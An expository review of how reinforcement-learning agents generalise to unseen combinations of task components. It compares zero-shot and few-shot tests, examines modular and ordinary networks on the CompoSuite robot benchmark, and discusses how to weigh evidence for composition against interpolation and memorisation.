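# Zero-shot and few-shot generalisation to unseen task combinations in reinforcement learning, and what it shows about compositional understanding

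## Tasks built from components, and two ways to test new combinations

Compositional generalisation in reinforcement learning is the ability of a trained agent to carry out a task that combines familiar elements in a way its training never included. For example, a robot controller that has practised lifting boxes with one arm and plates with another might be asked to lift plates with the arm it has used only for boxes. Researchers test this ability in two main ways. In a zero-shot test, they tell the agent which elements make up the new task and measure its performance without further training. In a few-shot test, they normally don't tell it, and it has to find out from a little experience. This ability matters in practice because nobody can train a robot on every combination of machine, object and job. It also bears on whether the agent has separate knowledge of a task's parts and some general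 way of joining them, or relies on similarities to tasks it has met before.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and reward. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation (the state) and chooses an action, after which the environment moves to a new state and pays out a number (the reward). For a robot arm the state might consist of joint angles and the position of an object. The action might be a set of new target angles, and the reward might grow as the gripper nears the object and jump when the lift succeeds. The agent's rule for choosing is its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. Today the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise the reward that the agent can expect over an episode, one attempt at the task from start to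 finish. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity to maximise in a form that amounts to

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E stands for the average over many episodes, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A task is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and a reward rule. Changing the arm changes the transition rule, because the same command moves the gripper somewhere else, while changing the goal changes the reward rule. In multi-task training, a single policy with one set of weights practises on many tasks. The training procedure doesn't determine whether the policy shares what it learns between tasks or sets aside separate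 capacity for each.

### A grid of arms and objects

In one example, one of three commercial robot arms (KUKA's IIWA, Kinova's Jaco or Franka's Panda) must lift a box, a plate or a dumbbell. The gripper must grasp the box from above, the plate by its edge and the dumbbell by its bar.

| | Box | Plate | Dumbbell |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IIWA** | training | training | unseen |
| **Jaco** | training | unseen | training |
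| **Panda** | unseen | training | training |

Each arm and each object is a component, an element that recurs across many tasks. An axis is a set of components from which each task uses exactly one. Here the arms form one axis and the objects form another. The agent trains on six cells. The other three are unseen combinations, whose two components both appeared in training but never together.

*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) sets out the same requirement for language tasks and adds that training must also have shown the rule for combining the components. In its example, a toy command language, a model that has seen "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" can fairly be tested on "jump twice and turn left", because it has seen both pieces and the use of "and" to join commands. On the grid, the rule is always to use a given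 arm on a given object, so the condition holds.

Coverage, the share of the grid that training includes, also matters, as does which combinations are included. Suppose the agent trained only on the IIWA with the box, the Jaco with the plate and the Panda with the dumbbell. It would have seen every component, but always the same object with each arm, so it would have had no way to learn that arms and objects vary independently. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about training sets in which two factors are closely correlated.

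Real grids are larger. CompoSuite, the simulated benchmark used in *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025), has 256 tasks built from four axes with four components each. Policies can also do much worse on unpractised cells than on practised ones. In *Zero-Shot Compositional Generalization for Embodied Manipulation*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on some pairings of robot and task and withheld others. They used imitation learning, which copies demonstrations and uses no rewards. When π0.5, a general-purpose robot model, predicted joint commands directly, it succeeded in 97.1% of attempts at the seen pairings in one simulator and 17.0% at the withheld ones. Their own method, which uses the known geometry of each robot to turn one robot's demonstrations into targets for another, raised success on the withheld pairings to 33.6% and barely changed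 it on the seen ones.

### Telling the agent what the task is

A policy for many tasks usually needs information about which task it is doing, since the same state can require different actions depending on the arm or the goal. A task descriptor is an input that identifies the components of the current task. On the grid it could be six digits, three for the arms and three for the objects, with a 1 for each component in use. The IIWA with the plate is 100 010, and the Jaco with the dumbbell is 010 001. The unseen pairing of the IIWA with the dumbbell is 100 001, and the agent has seen both of its 1s in training, but in different tasks.

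The format of the six-digit descriptor helps the network generalise. If the experimenter instead numbered the nine tasks and switched on one digit out of nine, the digit for an unseen task would be 0 throughout training, and the network could not learn what it means. Beck and colleagues note that generalisation may be impossible with such one-hot labels. Zero-shot success with the six-digit descriptor therefore shows that the network can use a breakdown into parts that the experimenter supplied. The test does not require the network to discover that breakdown itself.

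### The two tests and the four cases

The zero-shot test measures how well an agent performs on an unseen combination with no training on it. The agent is normally given a task descriptor. Kirk and colleagues rule out any additional training in the test tasks and any data from them, but they allow a policy with memory to adjust within the one episode that is scored.

The few-shot test measures performance on an unseen combination after the agent has had a little experience or a few demonstrations of it, normally without a task descriptor. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Autonomous Inference of Subtask Dependencies* (2020) describes the usual form, an adaptation phase on one fixed task followed by a test phase that measures the adapted behaviour. Adaptation can update the network's weights through a few steps of further training, or it can change only the contents of the network's memory.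 Beck and colleagues define the "shot" K as the number of episodes the agent may spend exploring before its rewards begin to count.

The two tests differ both in whether the agent is told what the components are and in whether it gets experience of the new task. Combining these options gives four cases.

| | No experience of the new task | A little experience |
|---|---|---|
| **Told the components** | the zero-shot test | descriptor plus practice |
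| **Not told** | observation alone | the few-shot test |

In the zero-shot test, the agent must turn the descriptor 100 001 into the right behaviour without practice. If it is allowed to practise, a good score is harder to interpret, because ordinary learning may have corrected mistakes the agent made when it first combined the parts. Its score on the first attempt is then better evidence of how well it combines the parts than its score on the last.

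Without a descriptor or practice, a policy with memory can still identify the task partway through its only attempt if its observations distinguish the tasks. For example, a camera image may show a plate, and the way the joints respond to the first few commands may show which arm the policy is controlling. If nothing it observes distinguishes the tasks, it can do no better than one compromise behaviour for all of them.

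The few-shot agent has to identify the components and then act on them. Beck and colleagues describe a family of methods that infer the task explicitly, to reduce the problem to the easier one in which the agent knows the task. An agent that could lift a dumbbell with any arm may still fail, only because it never worked out that it was facing a dumbbell. If the practice lasted long enough, an agent may also succeed by learning the task more or less from scratch.

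Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of attempts in the zero-shot test and 50% in the few-shot test (the figures are invented). The 30-point drop equals the loss from removing the descriptor minus the gain from practice, but we can't work out either amount from these two scores alone. Separating them requires a third test, with neither descriptor nor practice. If the agent succeeds in 10% of attempts there, then removing the descriptor lowered its success rate by 70 points and practice raised it by 40.

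"Zero-shot" has a second meaning in the field that can mislead readers. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, use it for agents that must handle a new reward function immediately, without fine-tuning or planning, while the rest of the environment stays the same. These agents receive the reward function itself rather than a list of components, and "compositional" refers to a way of computing the value of actions from an intermediate quantity learned beforehand. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy even in this setting, because nobody has fixed how much computation an agent can do at test time and still count as zero-shot.

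### Functional, temporal and logical composition

Results about one kind of composition don't necessarily apply to another. In *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks*, Mendez and Eaton (2022) illustrate the main contrast between kinds of composition using the example of an IIWA arm that picks up a can and puts it down elsewhere.

In functional composition, all the parts contribute to the action at every time step. For example, one part finds where to grasp the can, another plans a path, and a third turns the plan into joint commands. If a Jaco replaces the IIWA, only the part that produces joint commands has to change. The tasks in the grid of arms and objects are functionally composed, because the right command at any moment depends on both the arm and the object.

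In temporal composition, the parts are skills used one at a time in sequence, such as grasping, lifting and placing. When the task changes to putting a can on a shelf, the agent can reuse its grasping and lifting skills.

Logical composition joins goals by AND, OR and NOT. An agent that has learned to fetch red things and, separately, to fetch mugs would fetch a red mug for "red AND mug", and a mug of some other colour for "mug AND NOT red". *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines these operations exactly for tasks that differ only in the rewards of their end states. For each task, the agent learns how good every possible end state would be, including the wrong ones. To combine two tasks, it takes the smaller of their values for each end state for AND and the larger for OR, with no further training. The agent learns only the individual tasks, since the researchers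 wrote the rule for combining them. As *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, the guarantees cover only tasks of reaching a goal in an environment without randomness, though in practice the method tolerates some randomness.

### Three rival explanations of success

Suppose the agent lifts the dumbbell with the IIWA, a pairing it never practised. This has three possible explanations, which predict different patterns across the rest of the grid.

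Composition means that the agent solves the task by reusing separately learned parts and a general way of combining them. To lift the dumbbell with the IIWA, for example, it combines what it learned about the IIWA from the box and the plate with what it learned about dumbbells from the Jaco and the Panda. Such an agent should succeed in all three unseen cells, about as often as in the trained cells in the same row and column. Its mistakes should also be tied to individual components, so if it tends to drop plates, it should drop them with every arm, including the Jaco.

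Interpolation means that the agent blends its responses to similar training tasks, without separable parts. An agent that interpolates should succeed when the right behaviour lies between behaviours it already has, and do worse as the new task moves away from them. Blending would work well if the box, plate and dumbbell were replaced by three boxes of slightly different sizes. It should mostly fail with the actual objects, because averaging a grip from above and a grip on an edge gives a slanting grip that would not hold any of them.

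An agent that memorises reuses a stored response to one particular training task. On the unseen cell, it might run its routine for the IIWA with the box, which approaches the dumbbell from above, or its routine for the Jaco with the dumbbell, which puts the IIWA's gripper in the wrong place. It should succeed only where one of the six stored routines happens to work unchanged on the new task, so it can score no higher than the best of those routines.

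Composition and interpolation are harder to separate than these descriptions suggest. Suppose the correct command in each cell were a number for the arm plus a number for the object. The agent could then calculate the command for the IIWA with the dumbbell from three cells it has practised, by adding the commands for the IIWA with the box and the Jaco with the dumbbell, then subtracting the command for the Jaco with the box. This is better counted as composition with a very simple rule, even though it resembles blending neighbouring cells, because it gives the right answer only if every command splits into an arm part and an object part. Commands for real arms do not add up like this, so a composing agent needs a richer way of combining the parts.

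The word "interpolation" also causes confusion because it has two meanings. Kirk and colleagues call a test on unseen combinations "combinatorial interpolation" when each factor of the test task takes a value within the range covered in training. Interpolation can also be an explanation of how the agent arrives at its behaviour. An agent can pass a test of combinatorial interpolation by composing rather than by interpolating in this second sense.

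Training data alone do not determine the right behaviour in an unseen cell. In *Relational Structural Causal Models*, Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026) prove a related result for causal models: without further assumptions, observations of some combinations of objects do not determine what happens in an unseen one. In their traffic example, at most one signal affects each car in the observed scene. That scene fits a rule that a car tends to brake if any of its signals shows "walk" to pedestrians, but it fits equally well a rule that the car tends to brake if an odd number of them do. For a car with two signals, both showing "walk", and nobody crossing, the first rule gives an 80% chance of braking and the second gives 20%. An agent that gets unseen cells right, other than by luck, must likewise rely on an assumption, whether from its architecture, its training method or the form of its descriptor.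 The three explanations are guesses about what that assumption is.

An agent could well compose across objects but memorise across arms, so one explanation need not cover everything it does. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) places both brains and artificial systems on a spectrum from memorisation, through the reuse of cached results, to full composition.

### How much a result counts

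The standard measure of evidence for one explanation over another is the likelihood ratio, which here is the probability of the result if the agent is using composition, divided by its probability if the rival explanation is correct. Multiplying the odds on composition before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A result that composition predicts therefore supports composition only to the extent that composition makes it more probable than the rivals do.

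Success on an unseen pairing can be weaker evidence of composition than it seems, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the three objects are boxes of nearly the same size, and the agent succeeds on an unseen pairing. The probability of that success is 0.9 if the agent composes, and still 0.8 if it interpolates, because the grip hardly differs from box to box. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, so someone who began at even odds between the two explanations should now give composition a probability of about 53%.

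Suppose instead that the objects are the box, the plate and the dumbbell, and that the agent succeeds in all three unseen cells. Even an agent that composes might fail in one of them, so the probability of this result is only 0.6 if the agent composes, compared with 0.05 if it interpolates. The likelihood ratio is 12, which raises a prior probability of 50% to about 92%. The harder test therefore gives much stronger evidence for composition, although its result was less probable under composition than the easier test's result.

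An easy test can give stronger evidence against composition than for it. On the similar boxes, a failure has probability 0.1 under composition and 0.2 under interpolation, so it halves the odds on composition, whereas a success would barely change them.

The ratio also has to be calculated separately for each rival explanation. Suppose a success has probability 0.6 under composition, 0.05 under memorisation and 0.5 under interpolation (invented figures again). The success is then strong evidence against memorisation (a ratio of 12) but almost none against interpolation (a ratio of 1.2). Showing that no stored routine could have solved the task rules out only memorisation. Nobody knows these probabilities in real studies, but researchers can estimate them by building agents that can only memorise or only interpolate and measuring how often they succeed on the same cells.

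### Ability, structure and understanding

Strong evidence can support claims of very different scope. The most modest claim is that an agent succeeds at a given rate on a particular kind of unseen combination when it has particular information. A test on held-out cells measures this ability directly.

A claim about internal structure is a claim that the network contains separable parts, such as one for dumbbells that the agent uses with every arm. In a modular network, designers build in at least the outline of this structure, because the network consists of separate parts that the descriptor selects and connects. In an ordinary network, the structure is a hypothesis. Behaviour can support it by being more likely if the structure exists than if it doesn't, or through the systematicity argument, according to which families of related abilities like these require structured representations.

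An agent has compositional understanding if it not only succeeds at a task but also represents the task's parts and how they combine. Whether agents have it is disputed, and internal structure alone does not establish it. A typewriter has separable parts and a general way of combining them to type new words, but it does not understand spelling.

There is no agreed way to measure even the middle claim. Mendez and Eaton report that the field has no consensus on how to assess the compositional solutions its methods find, partly because it lacks precise definitions. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues (2026), in *Beyond Mimicry*, object that average scores cannot distinguish memorised trajectories from compositional understanding, since an agent with 90% accuracy may be replaying what it has seen and failing badly on anything new. They propose measuring how far a test can depart from the training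 tasks before success falls below a chosen level. This is more informative than an average, because two agents with the same average can start failing at quite different points, but it still measures only ability, not understanding. They also claim that an agent that fails in their framework, which removes hidden information and chance, must lack compositional understanding. That does not follow, because an agent may also fail by not recognising the block or by being unable to carry out the grasp, both of which are on their own list of possible failures.

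## Tests with a task descriptor

Zero-shot tests are easiest to control in simulation, where researchers can build every combination, choose which ones the agent practises, and tell it which components each task has. Much of this work uses *CompoSuite* (Mendez, Hussing and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of 256 simulated robot tasks.

### The CompoSuite tasks

In every CompoSuite task, a robot arm must move an object, usually around an obstacle. The table lists the components on each of the four axes.

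| Axis | Components |
|---|---|
| **Arm** | IIWA, Jaco, Panda, Gen3 |
| **Object** | box, hollow box, plate, dumbbell |
| **Obstacle** | none, wall in front of the object, doorway in front of the object, wall in front of the goal |
| **Objective** | pick and place, push, drop in a trash can, put on a shelf |

The components within an axis require different behaviour. The hollow box is too wide for the gripper to hold like the ordinary box, so the arm has to grip one edge. The wall and the doorway stand in the same place in front of the object, but each blocks the part the other leaves open, so a path that gets past one runs into the other. In push tasks, the simulator ends the attempt if the arm lifts the object, because otherwise an agent could succeed by picking it up. Mendez and colleagues intended these differences to make a policy for one task very unlikely to succeed at another.

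The descriptor has 16 digits, four per axis. In one ordering of the components, the Gen3 pushing a plate with no obstacle is 0001 0010 1000 0100. The agent needs the descriptor because the rest of its input gives the positions and orientations of the object and the obstacle but not their shapes, so the same values could describe a plate or a dumbbell, and a wall or a doorway.

The study compared two kinds of agent that share knowledge between tasks. The ordinary agent is a single network that takes in the descriptor along with everything else. The modular agent consists of 16 small networks, one per component, and the descriptor selects the four that the task needs. They form a chain:

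obstacle → object → objective → robot

The obstacle module turns the obstacle's position into a list of numbers. The object module combines this list with the object's position and passes a new list to the objective module, which adds the goal's position. The robot module adds the state of the joints and outputs a command of seven target joint angles and a signal to open or close the gripper. Nobody specifies what the numbers passed between modules should mean, and training shapes them only through the reward.

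The two agents have about the same total number of weights, and both trained for 10 million steps on each training task. As a baseline, the researchers trained a separate network on each task.

### Results on unseen combinations

The table gives the agents' success rates on tasks outside the training set, averaged over three training runs.

| Training tasks | Ordinary agent | Modular agent |
|---|---|---|
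| 224 of all 256 | 41% | 88% |
| 56 of all 256 | 18% | 8% |
| 32 of the 64 with the IIWA | 49% | 12% |
| 32 of the 64 with pick and place | 22% | 40% |
| 32 of the 64 with the hollow box | 13% | 12% |
| 32 of the 64 with no obstacle | 18% | 9% |
| 56, only one with pick and place | 9% | 1% |
| 56, only one with the hollow box | 9% | 1% |
| 56, only one with the wall in front of the object | 3% | 1% |
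| 56, only one with the IIWA | 0% | 0% |

With 224 training tasks, the modular agent did more than twice as well as the ordinary one. With 56, the ordinary agent did better, but neither did well. For all but one of the 256 tasks, at least one agent in the study succeeded some of the time, so impossible tasks don't explain the failures.

These scores depend both on how well an agent learned its training tasks and on how much of that success carries over to new ones. The single-task networks succeeded about 40% of the time on the tasks they had practised. With 56 training tasks, both shared agents did slightly better than that on practised tasks but lost more than half of their success on unseen ones. With 224 training tasks, the ordinary agent did no better on its training tasks than before, so its 41% success on unseen tasks was close to its success on practised ones. The modular agent roughly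 doubled its training success and carried it over to unseen tasks. The ordinary agent's low score with 224 training tasks therefore comes more from difficulty learning them than from difficulty recombining them.

Mendez and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network uses separate capacity for each task and gradually runs out of it. This may explain why its training success didn't rise, but it can't be the full explanation, because a network that kept every task entirely separate would have learned nothing it could apply to a new one.

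The split with 224 training tasks is also a fairly easy test. Each pair of components, such as the Panda arm and the plate, appears in 16 tasks, and a random split puts about 14 of them in the training set. The agent has almost certainly practised any three of an unseen task's four components together. With 56 training tasks, the chance that it has practised a given three together is only about 53%. *A Large Recurrent Action Model* (2024) uses a stricter split of the same benchmark, holding out all 16 tasks that pair the Panda with the wall in front of the object. Even an agent trained on all the other 240 tasks has never steered that arm around that wall.

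Some axes are harder than others. Each of the four settings with 32 training tasks fixes one component, varies the other three axes, and trains the agent on half of the 64 resulting tasks. The ordinary agent reached 49% when the arm was fixed, but only 13% to 22% when the arm varied, which changes the effect of every command.

### Why modules need many combinations

The modular agent does poorly with 56 training tasks, even though its structure matches the tasks exactly. Mendez and colleagues conclude that it has to train on a large portion of the tasks, and the reason may be how its modules connect. Each robot module receives the combined output of the obstacle, object and objective modules, which have 64 possible combinations. With 56 training tasks spread evenly, each robot module trains on about 14 of those combinations. It isn't trained to handle the other 50, so it can come to depend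 on quirks of the numbers it receives in those 14. With 224 training tasks, it trains on about 56 of the 64, and whatever works for all of those is much more likely to work for the remaining eight.

Each module also trains on fewer tasks, on average a quarter of the training tasks. A task with the Jaco, for example, updates only one of the four robot modules, whereas it can update weights throughout the ordinary network.

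These two reasons don't explain all of the scores. When every task was pick and place, the modular agent reached 40%. When every task used the hollow box, it reached only 12%, although its training covered the same share of the tasks.

Restricted sampling limits one component to a single training task. In one version, the training set has 56 tasks, only one of which is pick and place, and the test consists of other pick-and-place tasks. The researchers restricted components that had been easy to learn, so that failures would not just reflect a difficult component. The ordinary agent succeeded in 9% of attempts and the modular agent in 1%. Both had scored higher with 56 randomly chosen tasks, so the small number of training tasks can't be the only cause of the low scores.

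In this setting the pick-and-place module trains with only one obstacle, one object and one arm. It can learn the whole of that task, including behaviour specific to the object, without any penalty in training. An agent with good separate knowledge of arms and objects from the other 55 tasks could in principle work out what pick and place itself contributes, but it can earn full reward in training without doing so.

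### Two checks on how the agents succeed

The ordinary agent's success on unseen tasks might come from memorisation. To test this, Mendez and colleagues took each unseen task on which an agent had some success and, among the training tasks that differed from it in one component, found the one whose policy did best on the unseen task. If the agent was reusing that policy, the policy's success rates should predict the agent's. R², the share of the variation in the agent's success rates that a straight-line relationship with the policy's accounts for, was 0.19 for the ordinary agent and 0.03 for the modular one. They concluded that the ordinary agent was unlikely to be reusing policies for other tasks, and was instead exploiting the tasks' compositional structure.

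The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second, because the check doesn't rule out the agent blending what it learned from several neighbouring tasks. Suppose an unseen task requires turning a joint to 30 degrees, with an error of up to 10 degrees allowed. One neighbouring task requires 10 degrees and another requires 50. The policy for either neighbour would fail on the unseen task, but a network that averages the two would turn the joint to 30 degrees and succeed. If many of the agent's successes happened this way, no single neighbour would predict them well, and R² would be low even though the agent was interpolating. A low R² is therefore about as likely under interpolation as under composition, and does little to distinguish them.

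The check doesn't fully exclude memorisation either. The researchers picked the best neighbour after seeing how all the candidates performed, but an agent that copies a neighbour can't know in advance which is best. If it often copied a worse one, its success might correlate only weakly with the best neighbour's. A more informative test would be whether the agent did better than its best stored policy, which memorisation can't explain. R² can also be low because the success rates hardly vary. This may apply to the modular agent, which averaged 88% after training on 224 tasks and so can't have had many low scores.

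Mendez and colleagues also gave the agent wrong descriptors, which tests whether it uses the descriptor at all. Some agents do neglect such input. *ManipScope* (2026), for example, cites robot policies that fall back on the task they practised in a given scene when instructed to do something else. But a drop in success with a wrong descriptor would fit all three explanations. An agent that composes would use the wrong part, one that interpolates would blend the wrong neighbours, and one that memorises would retrieve the wrong routine. The modular agent's success is almost certain to drop, because the wrong descriptor selects a different module.

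The kind of mistake the agent makes would be more informative than its success rate. Suppose the object is a box, but the descriptor wrongly indicates a plate, and the agent has never practised the combination in that descriptor. If the arm still avoids the wall and heads for the right bin, but tries to grip the box as if it were a plate, then the object digits affect only the grip. A compositional agent should make this mistake, whereas an agent that had memorised whole tasks probably would not.

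### Learning from recorded data

The CompoSuite agents learned by trial and error, and in several settings they failed more than half of their attempts even on tasks they had practised. That makes it hard to tell whether they failed to combine the parts or never learned them properly. *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues, 2023) reduced this problem by training agents on recordings. It released a million recorded steps for each of the 256 tasks, at several levels of skill. The simplest method tested was behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the recorded action from the state. Another was implicit Q-learning, which uses the recorded rewards to favour better actions.

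The expert recordings come from an agent that succeeded in about 90% of attempts on every task. An ordinary network trained by behavioural cloning on the recordings for 224 tasks succeeded in 87% of attempts on those tasks and 73% on the 32 unseen ones. A modular network reached 97% and 88%. An ordinary network can therefore do well on unseen combinations, at least with this many training tasks and good examples to copy.

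The source of the recordings may have helped the modular network. Hussing and colleagues produced the expert data with one modular agent trained on all 256 tasks, including those later used as unseen tasks. The agent used the same set of modules to generate commands for every task, so the recordings follow a consistent scheme. A network with a similar modular design is well placed to learn that scheme. Recordings from 256 unrelated experts would probably be harder to learn from and might reduce the modular network's advantage.

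Another of their tests combines expert data for 76 tasks with data for another 148 from barely trained agents, which succeed about 1% of the time. Every component appears equally often in the expert data, so an agent that could separate skill with an arm from skill with an object would have expert examples of every component to draw on. Ordinary cloning succeeded in only 7% of attempts on unseen tasks, compared with 21% when all 224 training tasks came with mediocre data, although the two training sets contain a similar number of successful attempts. Hussing and colleagues suggest that the ordinary agents had learned something like an average policy instead of extracting the structure of the tasks. The modular networks did better but were still far from optimal.

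Restricted sampling remained difficult even with expert data. When only one of the 56 training tasks used the IIWA, success on the unseen IIWA tasks ranged from 2% for ordinary cloning to 18% for modular Q-learning. Across all four restricted components, the range was 2% to 25%. Modular cloning succeeded in at least 97% of attempts on its training tasks in all four settings, so poor learning of those tasks can't explain its failures on the unseen ones.

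Even so, modular cloning beat ordinary cloning for all four restricted components, whereas the modular agent that learned by trial and error never beat the ordinary one under restricted sampling. Both studies used 56 training tasks, so the modular agent's structure and the number of tasks can't fully explain its earlier disadvantage. The difficulty of learning each task by trial and error probably contributed.

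### Generating the missing experience

A newer approach creates artificial experience of the unseen tasks. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* used the 64 IIWA tasks but kept real recordings for only 14. The researchers trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, to produce artificial recordings for whatever task a descriptor specifies. For each unseen task, the model generated about a million steps, and the researchers trained a new policy on them and tested it in the simulator. If the policy's success rate passed a threshold, initially 80%, they added the artificial recordings to the training set for the next round.

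After four rounds, the policies succeeded in about 55% of attempts on the 32 test tasks, up from about 33% at the start. Only the starting figure is close to a zero-shot result, because the later rounds depend on trial runs in the unseen tasks, about 20,000 steps for each. These runs don't update any weights directly, but they determine which artificial data the model learns from, so the agent benefits from a little experience as well as being told the components. The researchers also kept the best policy they found for each task, based on ten attempts per policy, which inflates the scores because some of the best results are lucky. They report that the average score rose in much the same way from round to round, so luck doesn't account for the improvement.

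The trial runs alone could not have produced this result. A standard learning method that started from the same 14 sets of recordings and practised for 100,000 steps on each unseen task had almost no success.

Artificial data was more useful, too, when more tasks had real recordings. The researchers also tested a generator without modular structure on the full set of 256 tasks. When more than 182 of them had real recordings, policies trained on the generator's output came within 15% of the reward earned by policies trained on real data. When only 56 did, the gap was much larger.

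### Instructions as descriptors

Before CompoSuite, *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Singh and colleagues, 2017) tested an agent on unseen combinations of actions and objects in a 3D world built in Minecraft. Each instruction, such as "pick up pig", paired one of three actions (visit, pick up or transform) with a type of object, and the agent trained on only some of the pairs. With ordinary training, it succeeded in 99.8% of attempts on the instructions it had practised and 34.8% on unseen ones. The agent received the action and the object as separate inputs, so dividing a descriptor into parts does not guarantee generalisation.

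Oh and colleagues then added a training objective based on analogies. The network converts each instruction g into a list of numbers φ(g), and the new objective pushes the differences between these lists to match:

φ(pick up, pig) − φ(visit, pig) ≈ φ(pick up, cat) − φ(visit, cat)

Other terms keep the lists for different instructions apart, since otherwise the network could satisfy the equation by making all the lists identical. If "pick up cat" is the unseen instruction, the equation determines its list from the other three. The objective needs only the instruction, so the researchers can apply it to tasks that the agent never attempts. Adding this objective raised success on unseen instructions to 99.5%.

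The researchers describe the analogy objective as a way to inject prior knowledge, and another of their experiments shows how much it can add. The instruction "interact with" meant "pick up" for some objects and "transform" for others, and the agent practised it with only some of the objects. Without analogies, it succeeded in 2.2% of attempts with the remaining objects, because it had no information about which group they belonged to. Success rose to 99.7% when the researchers applied analogies only within each group, which in effect gave the agent that information.

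The same study tested temporal composition, which means carrying out several instructions in sequence. A second network, the controller, received a list of instructions and selected which one to carry out at each moment. After training on lists of four instructions, it completed 95% of lists of that length. It completed 75% of lists of 20 instructions when all of them had appeared in training, and 56% when some had not.

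The fall from 95% to 75% overstates how much less reliable the controller was on longer lists, because one mistake makes the whole list count as a failure. If mistakes are independent, completing 95% of lists of four means getting each instruction right 98.7% of the time (0.95 to the power 1/4), and completing 75% of lists of 20 means getting each one right 98.6% of the time. The controller was therefore about as reliable on each instruction in a long list as in a short one. For the lists with unseen instructions, the per-instruction figure is 97.1%.

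An agent can also memorise the text it is given. In *BabyAI++* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2020), an agent crosses a grid where coloured tiles have special effects, such as ending the attempt or reversing its movement. Sentences describe each colour's effect, and some pairings of colour and effect occur only in the test. On the simplest level, an agent that saw only the grid succeeded in 95.8% of attempts in training and 93.7% in the test. Adding the text through FiLM, an established method for combining text and images, raised training success to 98.6% but lowered test success to 85.5%. Cao and colleagues suspect that this network memorised whole sentences instead of learning what the words mean. Since the test mixed old and new pairings, the drop on the new ones alone was probably larger.

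Their own network learns to match each sentence to the tiles it describes. It scored 94.2% in the same test, barely more than the agent without text, but 68.3% against 52.1% on a harder level. As with the analogies, generalisation improved when the designers built in more of the task's structure.

### What the designers supplied

The modular agent's 88% is the best zero-shot score in the original CompoSuite study, but it isn't good evidence that an agent can discover how tasks break into parts. The designers chose the 16 parts, connected them to the descriptor and fixed their order. They also divided the state, so the object module receives information only about the object and the robot module only about the arm, apart from what earlier modules pass on. Mendez and colleagues advise researchers to report whether an agent receives this division, because otherwise comparisons are unfair. Hussing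 and colleagues say a limitation of their datasets is that the observations explicitly reveal the structure of the tasks.

In such an agent, the internal parts are separable before training begins. The zero-shot test shows that parts trained in some combinations also work in others. Separability alone does not ensure this, since the same architecture managed only 8% with 56 training tasks. For the modules to work in new combinations, training had to give their outputs a common format that other modules could use. The 88% result is strong evidence that it did, but people chose the parts that the format connects.

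Supporters of modular networks can reply that engineers usually know the components. Someone who installs a Jaco arm knows which arm it is, so there is little point in training a network to identify it. This is a good reason to use modules in practical robotics, but their success isn't evidence that networks can discover the components on their own.

The work on artificial data suggests which parts of the supplied structure matter. Its network has a separate encoder for each component, a small network that converts information about that component into a common form, but learns how to connect them. Used directly as a policy, this design succeeded almost twice as often on unseen tasks as the hand-built chain. The designers' ordering was therefore unnecessary and may have been harmful, although some of the improvement could come from the new design's different kind of network. The division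 into components seems to matter more. Among the data generators, a version that cut the input into equal pieces regardless of meaning did worst, one with an encoder per axis did better, and one with an encoder per component did best.

*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Language-Encoded Gated Policy Networks* (2025) removes the fixed link between descriptor and parts. Its agent, LEXPOL, has a gate that learns to combine several policies based on a written task description. In one experiment, each policy was an expert already trained on a single task, and only the gate learned. The gate combined these policies to produce suitable behaviour for new descriptions and unseen combinations of tasks. However, people still chose the experts, and because the gate mixes their outputs, it could be interpolating between them.

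Ordinary networks provide better evidence about discovery, because their designers supply the descriptor but no modules. They succeeded in 41% of attempts on unseen CompoSuite tasks when trained by trial and error, and in 73% when trained on expert recordings. But they had trained on 224 of the 256 tasks, so almost every unseen task had many close neighbours, and interpolation could account for much of their success. With less coverage their success fell to 18%, and under restricted sampling it was 11% or lower in both studies. Both an agent that interpolates and one that composes but needs many examples to learn each part would show this decline.

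## Tests without a task descriptor

In addition to the zero-shot problem, the few-shot test requires the agent to identify the components before it can act on them. An agent that cannot solve the zero-shot problem will therefore usually fail the few-shot test too, unless it has enough practice to learn the task from scratch.

Mendez and colleagues define this test for CompoSuite, but all their results on unseen tasks come from agents that received the descriptor. The evidence on few-shot tests comes from other environments, only some of which build tasks by systematically combining components.

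### The cost of identifying components

Suppose an agent faces an unknown task from a grid of four axes with four components each, and each attempt tests one guess about one axis. It needs at most four attempts per axis, or 16 in total. An agent that can only test whole combinations may need 256 (4 × 4 × 4 × 4). If both try their options in random order, the first needs 10 attempts on average and the second about 128. A fifth axis would raise the maximum to 20 for the first agent and 1,024 for the second.

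The method that needs fewer trials works only if the feedback gives information about individual components. A success signal for the whole task doesn't, because an agent that grips the plate correctly but takes the wrong path gets the same zero as one that got everything wrong. Each failure therefore rules out only one combination. CompoSuite's rewards are more informative because they rise when the arm grips the object. A successful grip is evidence about the object even if the arm then hits a wall in front of the goal. The agent can identify some components without any reward. For example, the way the joints respond to commands can reveal which arm it is controlling.

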